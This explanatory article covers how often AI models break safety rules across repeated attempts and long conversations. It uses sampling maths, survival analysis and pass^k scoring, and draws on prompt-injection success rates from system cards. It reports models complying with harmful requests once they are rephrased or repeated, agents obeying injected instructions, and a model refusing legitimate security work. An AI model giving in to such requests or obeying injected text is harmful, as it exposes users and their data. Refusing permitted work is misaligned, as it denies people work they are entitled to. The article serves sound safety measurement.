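# Inconsistency across turns: AI models that usually behave well but sometimes do not

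## What is inconsistency across turns, and how does it differ from outright misbehaviour?

Inconsistency across turns is the tendency of an AI language model to follow a rule at most points in a conversation and break it at others. A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which carry out longer tasks step by step using other software. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to stay within the instructions of an operator or user. A well-trained model does so most of the time, and people who study inconsistency examine the occasions when it does not.

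Suppose a user asks a model ten times in one conversation for instructions for making a poisonous gas, sometimes in the same words and sometimes in others. The model refuses every request except the seventh, when it writes out the instructions. A test that grades each response separately gives the model 90%, which accurately describes its average response. But the user needed the instructions only once, and still has them after the model refuses the last three requests.

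A model that supplied the instructions on all ten requests would have a more obvious fault, which the first person to test it would find. The model in the example has evidently learned to refuse, since it did so nine times, but we still need to explain how it can also comply.

### How one prompt gets two answers

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives sampling as the unsurprising reason why ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question.

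Suppose that after some harmful request the model puts 90% of its probability on a first token that begins a refusal and 10% on the word "Sure". Nine times in ten the reply starts as a refusal and usually continues as one, because the model computes each later token from those already on the page. The tenth time it starts as help. The model and the request are the same in both cases. (Real replies are messier: a model can open with "Sure" and then back out, or open with a warning and then supply half the material.)

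A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the model's choice of each token is. If the model assigns token i a raw score z_i, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), so lowering the temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. A token that is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1 is 81 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so one would expect the variation to disappear.

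In practice, some variation remains even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines traced the remaining variation to the size of that batch, which changes with how busy the server is and alters the order of the arithmetic. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the text diverges from there. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at temperature 0 and compared the wording of the replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Some users also can't choose a low temperature. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1*, about a model launched in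 September 2026, tells customers to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it alone.

Since each reply is a draw, every prompt has a *failure probability*: the chance that one sampled response to it is unsafe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability and define it as follows. Let D(x) be the distribution of outputs that the model can give to prompt x, and let B(o) equal 1 if output o shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

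p(x) = the average of B(o) over outputs o drawn from D(x).

A single response is either bad or not, so testers estimate p(x), the probability of a bad response, by sampling many responses to the same prompt and counting the bad ones. When Jones and colleagues did this, they found many prompts with probabilities below 0.01 but above zero. Some were jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and anyone who had tried them once would probably have concluded that they didn't work.

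### Turns, trajectories and judges

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, or, for an agent, one step of its work. A *trajectory* is the whole conversation or agent run. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trajectory" for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, its calls to other software and the intermediate results. The ten requests for poisonous gas make up one trajectory, and so does an hour of work by a coding agent.

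An *unsafe response* is a reply or an action that breaks the rule under test. For a chatbot, the rule may be to withhold weapons instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents against more routine rules. The agents had to check the customer's identity, make no unauthorised changes, and charge and refund the right amount. In a summer 2026 review of agent simulations, researchers at Anthropic looked for two kinds of serious failure: harmful compliance, where the model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, where it acts on motives of its own. Either kind of failure can occur in just one of a hundred runs or in all of them.

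The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether a response broke the rule. In large experiments it is usually another language model with written criteria, and those criteria matter a good deal. Larsen's judges sorted each response into refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance. In twenty samples taken at several temperatures, one request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full answers. The estimated failure probability is 8/20, or 0.40, if partial help counts as safe, and 17/20, or 0.85, if it counts as unsafe.

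Judge models also label responses inconsistently, which accounts for a little of the apparent inconsistency in a model's behaviour. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 responses, and they chose the same label for 89.1% of them. One judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical text. Qwen 2.5 had produced five word-for-word identical responses at temperature 0 for each of 154 prompts, and the judge labelled the copies differently for nine of those prompts.

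For agents, the verdict also depends on what the judge examines. Anthropic's guide to testing gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation, so a judge who reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the agent booked it.

### Three ways of asking again

The user in the opening example repeated a request ten times, but "repeating a request" covers three procedures, and they change different things.

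One way to repeat a test is to open a fresh conversation and enter the same prompt again. The model has no record of the previous attempt, so the failure probability is unchanged, and any difference between the responses comes from sampling or from the small arithmetical effects described above.

Another is to reword the prompt. Even if the meaning stays the same, new wording changes the distribution from which the model draws its reply, so the probability of failure can be quite different. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey that found no agreed definition of consistency, describes the ideal as semantic consistency, meaning that prompts with the same meaning should get matching answers. Safety training does not reliably achieve this. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found in sixteen open models that refusal depends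 partly on grammar, with harmful requests more likely to get through when they are not phrased as direct commands. The paper points out that people vary their phrasing naturally, often without trying to evade a safeguard. Rewording can also add details that should make no difference. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that refuses a direct plea for help with building a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one.

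The remaining procedure is to ask again later in the same conversation. Before each reply, the model processes everything said so far. At the seventh turn of the example, its input contains six requests and six refusals as well as the new message, so the input is different even if the user types exactly the same words as before. The model's failure probability at turn seven is therefore conditional on the first six turns. We can find out only by experiment whether the earlier refusals make another refusal more likely or the user's persistence makes it less likely.

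Strictly speaking, "across turns" means a change of behaviour within one conversation or one agent run. Researchers also study variation due to random sampling and to wording, because a real conversation mixes all three. After a refusal, a user tends to rephrase the request, the history is a turn longer, and the software again samples the reply at random. If the model then complies, the transcript alone does not show which of these made the difference. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by sampling the identical prompt many times, and the effect of phrasing by rewording the prompt in a fresh conversation and sampling each version many times. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions and "robustness" for performance when the wording or the surroundings change.

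The internet company Cloudflare saw several kinds of inconsistency when it tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong security skills, on its own code. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to the same job after a change to the project's environment that had no bearing on the code. In another case it declined to write a demonstration exploit, but answered differently when the request was framed differently. Its responses to identical requests also varied from run to run. The refusals were arguably the mistakes here, since the work was legitimate and this version of the model lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available ones. Cloudflare nevertheless concluded that such refusals are real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary.

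A model is sometimes right to change its answer. For example, a customer-service agent may refuse to change a booking at turn two because the caller has not proved who they are, then change it at turn five once they have. It has followed the same rule both times. Novikova and colleagues note that apparent inconsistency may reflect useful adaptation to a user's needs. *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, criticises benchmarks that treat moral consistency as good without qualification. It proposes treating consistency as a norm that a model may set aside for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, provided it explains them clearly.

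Before counting a change of answer as a failure, the test's designer has to decide that nothing relevant changed. This is easy when the test repeats a prompt word for word in a fresh conversation, but it takes judgement when the user has claimed to be a toxicologist by turn seven of a long exchange, since the claim would matter if it were true and the model usually cannot check it.

### Occasional and systematic failure

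An *occasional failure* is an unsafe response from a model that usually behaves correctly in the same or a similar situation. A *systematic failure* is unsafe behaviour that occurs nearly every time the situation is repeated, and this is what people usually mean by outright misbehaviour. A single overall score can hide the difference. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

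Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 harmful prompts. Model A always complies with the same ten and always refuses the other ninety. Model B has a 10% chance of complying with each prompt. After one pass, each scores about 90%. On a second pass, A fails on the same ten prompts, while B fails on about ten, of which on average only one is a repeat from the first pass.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this with what they call outcome consistency. They take the success rate p on each task over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. The result is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. If a refusal counts as a success, then with enough runs A scores 1 and B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. A model can be consistent in this sense and still behave badly, since one that complied with all 100 harmful prompts every time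 would also score 1.

No sharp line separates the two kinds of failure, because failure probabilities range from near 0 to near 1. The label can also depend on how narrowly we describe the situation. If a model always complies with one phrasing of a request and refuses every other, its failure is systematic for anyone who knows that phrasing but looks occasional to everyone else. Researchers disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Irpan and colleagues argue that some alignment problems are better seen as consistency problems, and *The Hot Mess of AI* examines whether very capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by acting incoherently.

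The difference still matters a great deal in testing. A tester can expose a systematic failure with one attempt at the right prompt, and an engineer can then reproduce it, work on it and confirm that it is gone. An occasional failure may not appear on the tester's first attempt or when the engineer tries to reproduce it, so a clean result after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) treats unstable refusals as a direct challenge to the assumption, behind many safety benchmarks, that a single response represents how the model behaves. The remedy is to run the same test repeatedly, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests adding runs where results vary or where mistakes would have more serious consequences.

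If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, its users can learn which tasks those are and do them some other way. If it fails unpredictably, they have to check everything or accept that some failures will get through. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, with a person reviewing its work before anything takes effect, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone. Many prompts have failure probabilities well below one in ten, but the chance of at least one failure grows with every attempt, so a low rate is less reassuring the more times people are going to ask.

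## How quickly does a small failure rate add up?

Take a model whose chance of an unsafe response is p on every attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances on the next. Each attempt ends safely with probability 1 − p. Two in a row end safely with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Every other outcome includes at least one failure, so

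P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. An agent that takes 200 steps, with a 0.1% risk of breaking a rule at each step, breaks at least one in about 18% of its runs.

When p is small, the chance of no failures in n attempts, (1 − p)^n, is very close to e^(−np), where np is the average number of failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The average is one even though 37% of such batches contain no failures, because some contain two or more. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a developer needs p to be below about 0.001%, a hundredth of the rate above.

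The formula depends on independence, which real attempts may lack. A weaker result called the union bound does without it. If attempt i fails with probability p_i, then

P(at least one failure) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

The chance of at least one failure in a run of attempts can't exceed the sum of the failure rates for each attempt, because a run with two failures counts twice in the sum. For 100 attempts at 0.1%, this upper bound is 10%, barely above the 9.5% we get if the attempts are independent. For 1,000 attempts it is 100%, which is no use as a bound. The chance of at least one failure also can't be lower than the chance of failure on the riskiest attempt. So if we don't know how the attempts are related, we can only say that the total risk for 100 attempts at 0.1% is between 0.1% and 10%.

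### Three models with the same average

That range matters because safety tests usually report one average rate over many prompts. Suppose three models each fail 1% of the time on a large set of harmful prompts. The first, like model A above, always fails on the same 1% of prompts. The second, like model B, has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. The third has failure probabilities that vary widely between prompts, with most tiny and a few large. A tester tries each prompt repeatedly, in a fresh conversation each time, and counts the prompts that have produced at least one failure.

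| Attempts per prompt | Always fails on 1% of prompts | 1% chance on every prompt | Widely varying chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 37% |

The first two columns follow directly from the formula, with p equal to 0 or 1 for the first model and to 0.01 for the second. For the third we need a description of how the failure probabilities vary. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. It gives a failure probability θ the density

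f(θ) = θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b), the Beta function, is the integral of θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) from 0 to 1 and makes the total probability equal 1. The average of θ is a/(a + b). The third model has a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, so its average is 0.1/10, or 1%. Half of its prompts have a failure probability below 1 in 15,000, while about one prompt in 40 fails more than 10% of the time.

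A prompt with failure probability θ survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^n. To get the share of all prompts that survive, we average this over the distribution. Multiplying f(θ) by (1 − θ)^n only raises the exponent of (1 − θ) from b − 1 to b + n − 1, so the integral is another Beta function:

share of prompts with at least one failure = 1 − B(a, b + n) / B(a, b).

The ratio also equals a product that is easier to work out by hand:

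B(a, b + n) / B(a, b) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the first factor is 9.9/10 = 0.99, the second is 10.9/11 ≈ 0.991, and the hundredth is 108.9/109 ≈ 0.999. The product of all 100 factors is about 0.783, so about 22% of the prompts have failed at least once after 100 attempts.

The factors gradually approach 1 because the riskiest prompts fail early and drop out of the count. Before testing, the average chance of failure is 1%. Among prompts that have not failed in 100 attempts, it is 0.1/110, or about 0.09%. The average falls because the remaining prompts were mostly safe to begin with, not because any prompt became safer.

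When the failure rate varies between prompts, fewer prompts ever fail than if every prompt had the average rate. Suppose half the prompts have no risk and half have a 2% risk per attempt. After 100 attempts at each prompt, 87% of the risky half have failed at least once, which is 43% of the whole set. If every prompt had the average risk of 1%, the share would be 63%. Applying the simple formula to an average rate therefore overstates how many prompts will eventually fail, as long as repeated attempts at each prompt are independent.

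Whether the first model is the safest depends on how it is used. Someone who already knows its weak prompts gets an unsafe response every time. The model also has no advantage when a user sends 100 different prompts once each. If those prompts are chosen at random from the set, each has a 1% chance of producing a failure with any of the models, so the chance of at least one failure is 63% for all three.

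Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the Beta calculation to deliberate attempts to get round a model's refusals. They derive a simpler version for large n, in which the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to n^(−a). For the third model above, a tenfold increase in attempts reduces that share by only about a fifth, whereas with a = 1 it would reduce it by nine-tenths. The parameter a reflects how many requests have a success probability close to zero, which is hard to tell from the average success rate on single attempts.

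This can change which attack ranks as more effective. Feng and colleagues compared two kinds of attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The attack that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A company that tested its defences with one attempt per request would have prepared for the wrong attack. The researchers also use the formula to forecast success over many attempts from a small sample.

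### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published enough data on prompt injection to check these assumptions against real models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent fails if it obeys. Anthropic's system cards, the testing reports released with each new model, often give the attacker's success rate for one attempt and for many.

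According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. The 200-attempt figures equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for this kind of test, so presumably all 200 attempts failed in three of the 14 scenarios even without safeguards. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model.

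The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of this older model by the security firm Gray Swan. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, close to the observed figure, but 99% with 100. Variation between scenarios explains part of the difference. A Beta distribution of success rates across scenarios, chosen to match the first two figures, predicts about 85% with 100 attempts, which is still much too high. One possible reason is that some scenarios resisted almost every attempt, which a smooth curve fitted to the first ten attempts can't reveal.

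More recent models have much lower rates, so rounding becomes a problem. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, three models have the same attack success rate of 0.1% at one attempt on a Gray Swan test with 19 scenarios. At 100 attempts, the rates are 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent and the single-attempt rate were exactly 0.1%, the rate at 100 attempts would be 9.5%. But a published 0.1% could be a rounded value from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives a prediction between 4.9% and 13.9%. All three results are therefore roughly compatible with independence, but a persistent attacker succeeds twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5, a difference that doesn't show in the single-attempt scores.

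Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1's attack success rate was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15. Allowing for rounding, those figures fit independence, but only five attacks succeeded in more than 7,000 runs, which is too few to test it properly. Opus 5 went from 0.4% to 4.8% over 15 attempts, where independence predicts 5.8%, and Fable 5 went from 0.6% to 6.5%, where it predicts 8.6%. Rounding can't explain either shortfall. Both are modest, though, and the simple formula is a fair guide when rates are low and attempts are few. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate at 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

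Both cards also contain a more direct test. In some experiments, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. A browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario. If we assume that every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we can calculate the second number from the first. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, without the additional safeguards against prompt injection.

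| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
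| Fable 5.1, graphical interface | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |

In every row but the last, the successes fell in fewer scenarios than they would have if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed. The Opus 5 result on the graphical interface includes only five successes in 2,800 attempts, but all five were in the same scenario. If five successes were spread at random among 14 scenarios, they would all fall in the same one about once in 38,000 times. The last row has only two successes, in different scenarios, which is too few to conclude much either way.

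These results are evidence against a single failure rate for all scenarios, but they don't show that attempts within a scenario affect one another. The attempts could be independent, as Feng and colleagues assume, and still produce these results if some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

Part of the variation in Fable 5.1's behavior comes from the product using more than one model. When a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself and resisted every attack. The 9.26% in the table combines both models' results, so it is not the attack success rate for either one.

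The share of successful attempts and the number of vulnerable scenarios can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Each of the extra scenarios had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the two results, and a few lucky attempts probably explain the change. Still, someone who saw only one of the two measures could get the wrong impression of whether the safeguards helped.

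Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company's products because few developers publish such figures. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how success rates grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI published a single score and Google and Meta did not report this growth.

### When later attempts are more dangerous

So far the simple formula has overestimated the total risk, because failures cluster. It can also underestimate it badly. For a sequence of attempts in which the risk changes, let h_t be the chance of a failure at attempt t, given that there has been none before. Then

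P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n).

If attempts are independent and fail at a constant rate, h_t stays the same. In the Beta example, h_t falls from 1% to 0.09% over 100 attempts because each safe response is evidence that the prompt is safe. If h_t rises, an estimate based on the first attempt will be too low.

Suppose the risk of failure in a conversation is 0.1% at the first turn and grows by 0.1 percentage points each turn, reaching 5% at the fiftieth. A tester who measured only opening turns would put the risk over 50 turns at about 5%, but it is actually 73%. The union bound still holds, but using it correctly means adding up the actual risk at each turn, not multiplying the first turn's risk by 50.

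Some of Anthropic's results on long conversations are hard to explain by compounding alone. In tests on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an app gives a model), Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single messages that posed a potential risk. It behaved appropriately throughout only 54% of simulated conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. At a constant failure rate of 0.33%, a conversation would need to last for about 190 turns to go wrong that often. The comparison is rough, since the two tests use different criteria, and in the longer one another model plays a user with a particular aim and set of tactics. Still, a developer who had only the single-message score and the formula would have been far too optimistic. (Fable 5, the same underlying model, behaved appropriately in 96% of the conversations with the system prompt of the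 claude.ai app.)

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts has a similar effect. The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but a person who has watched 99 attempts fail may have worked out what to change. Gray Swan's automated attacker does some of this learning in advance, by practising on the test scenarios against earlier models. For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports that, in the same 40 coding scenarios and without the additional safeguards, the stronger attacker raised the success rate from 0.3% to 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5. Someone who treated the 0.3% rate as a fixed property of Sonnet 5 would have expected 200 attempts per scenario to succeed at least once in about 18 scenarios, but the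 stronger attacker succeeded in 36.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and gets hundreds of attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each additional attempt increases the risk of detection, which limits how many times they can try against one target. But an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand people whose agents read their inboxes, and no recipient would see more than one attempt. The thousand results would not be independent, since the message is identical. If the model almost always ignores that message, nearly all the copies will fail, but if the message works, the attacker may get into most of the inboxes at once.

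## How should a whole conversation or run be scored?

Suppose two models each hold ten conversations of ten turns, and each gives ten unsafe responses out of a hundred responses. The first model gives all ten in one conversation. The second gives one in every conversation, at the first turn of the first conversation, the second turn of the second, and so on.

| Score | All ten in one conversation | One in each conversation |
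|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 90% | 90% |
| Conversations with no unsafe response | 90% | 0% |
| Conversations still safe after five turns | 90% | 50% |

The *per-response rate*, the share of all responses that are unsafe, is 10% for both models. The *trajectory failure rate*, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response, is 10% for the first model and 100% for the second. A company choosing a model for a helpline would want the trajectory failure rate, because it measures the share of callers who will get an unsafe response.

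The trajectory failure rate counts a conversation with one unsafe response the same as a conversation with ten. That is reasonable if the first failure does all the harm, as when a model gives out weapons instructions, but less so if each failure adds to the damage, as when an agent deletes another folder at every step. Anyone who has labelled the individual responses can calculate both this rate and the per-response failure rate, so there is little reason to publish only one.

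### Scoring by the worst turn

Some judges rate each response on a scale, and a tester then has to reduce the ratings to one score for the conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, rates the safety of each turn from −3 to 3 and treats anything below 2 as a failure. A conversation with nine turns rated 3 and one rated −3 averages 2.4, which is above that threshold, but its *worst-turn score*, the lowest rating of any turn, is −3.

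Rabanser and colleagues do something similar with the severity of rule violations. A judge model grades each violation, and the grade becomes a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. Each task takes the weight of its worst violation, so a pile of minor slips can't outweigh one serious one. The safety score for an agent is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight among those tasks).

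Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They leave safety out because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon", and an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Such an agent has a safety score of 0.99, so if safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

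However, their separate safety score is still an average over tasks. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four low-severity ones. The first may have wiped a database while the second got a few details wrong, so it helps to look at frequency and severity separately. Conditional value at risk, the average over a fixed share of the worst cases, is a compromise between the overall average and the single worst case. It is also used as a training target.

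### When the first failure comes

Two models can have the same trajectory failure rate even though one usually fails at turn two and the other at turn nine. An operator could make the second model much safer by ending conversations after eight turns. Some researchers therefore record the *first failing turn* and analyze it with methods that medical statisticians developed to study patient survival. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), for example, measures when a model that started with a correct answer first gives a wrong one as the user pushes back over several rounds.

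Let T be the first failing turn. The survival function S(t) is the chance that T is later than t, meaning that the conversation is still safe after t turns. In terms of the changing risk h_t from the previous section, S(t) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_t).

If every conversation runs for the same number of turns, we can estimate S(t) by counting the conversations that are still safe. Real conversations often end early because the user has what they came for, and we never learn whether a later turn would have gone wrong. Statisticians call such cases censored. *SaFeR-Steer* uses the standard method for handling them, the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

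S(t) = product over turns i up to t of (1 − d_i / n_i),

where n_i is the number of conversations that reach turn i without a failure and d_i is the number that first fail there.

Suppose one of ten conversations fails at turn one, two end safely after turn three, and one of the remaining seven fails at turn five. The estimate for S(5) is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. Counting two failures in ten would give 80%, but that assumes the two short conversations would have stayed safe through turn five. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes they would have faced the same risks as the conversations that continued. That may also be wrong, for instance if users leave early when a model is unusually cautious.

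*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and summarises the curve by the area under it, called the restricted mean survival time. This equals the average first failing turn, counting runs that never fail as lasting to the limit. It is 9.1 and 5.5 turns for the two models in the table above.

### Repeating the whole run

These scores describe runs that have already happened. To find out whether a model would do as well again, testers repeat the same task from the start. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If success means a safe run, pass^k is the chance that all k runs are safe, and the attack success rate at k is 1 − pass^k.

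The share of tasks an agent solves at least once can be much larger than the share it solves every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, report that an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of a set of computer tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. That leaves about 42% that it solved on some runs but not others.

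Suppose a task succeeds in c of n runs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the standard estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. A simpler method, called the plug-in estimate, raises the observed success rate to the fifth power, and 0.8^5 is 33%.

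The gap arises because the simpler plug-in method can use the same run more than once. If we pick five different runs from the ten, the chances of success on each pick are 8/10, 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, because each success we pick leaves one fewer for the next pick. Multiplying these gives 22%. The plug-in method in effect puts each run back before the next pick, so the chance stays at 8/10.

For a given task with eight successes, 22% may be further from the truth than 33%. If the agent's real success rate is exactly 80%, for example, the correct pass^5 is 33%. But the tester doesn't know the real rate, and ten runs of an 80% agent could easily produce seven successes or ten. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power increases the estimate after a lucky result more than it lowers it after an unlucky one. Averaged over many sets of ten runs, the plug-in estimate is 41%, while the standard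 formula gives the correct 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why the plug-in estimate is too high on average whenever k is above one and the true rate is neither 0 nor 1.

The standard formula penalizes failures very heavily when k is close to n. For the same eight successes in ten, pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and pass^9 is zero. Doing many more than k runs fixes this, but it is expensive when each run takes an agent an hour.

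Both formulas also need complete, independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows the problem with applying the pass@k formula, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), to the separate checks within one run. One agent passes four of ten checks and another passes two of five, so each has passed 40%. Their pass@5 scores are 97.6% and 100%, and they differ only because the agents had different numbers of checks. Treating the ten turns of one conversation as ten runs would be the same mistake.

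### A change of ranking

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as processing refunds, changing hotel bookings and granting staff access to software. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. A run succeeds only if the agent leaves the company's database exactly as it should be, with nothing wrong, missing or extra. These are mostly failures of competence and not of safety, but the scoring problem is the same. The six models with the highest averages were:

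| Model | Average success | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 86.8% | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 88.6% | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra is fifth by average success but second by pass^20. Kimi-K3 has nearly the same average and solved far more tasks at least once, but it solved fewer than a third as many every time. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. GPT-6 Astra is more like the opening section's model A, whose failures repeat, and Kimi-K3 is more like model B. Someone who can check each result and start again may prefer Kimi-K3, but retrying works poorly for refunds because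 the model may already have paid out money in a failed attempt.

We couldn't have predicted these pass^20 scores from the average success rates. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when runs share conditions such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. Testers should therefore calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

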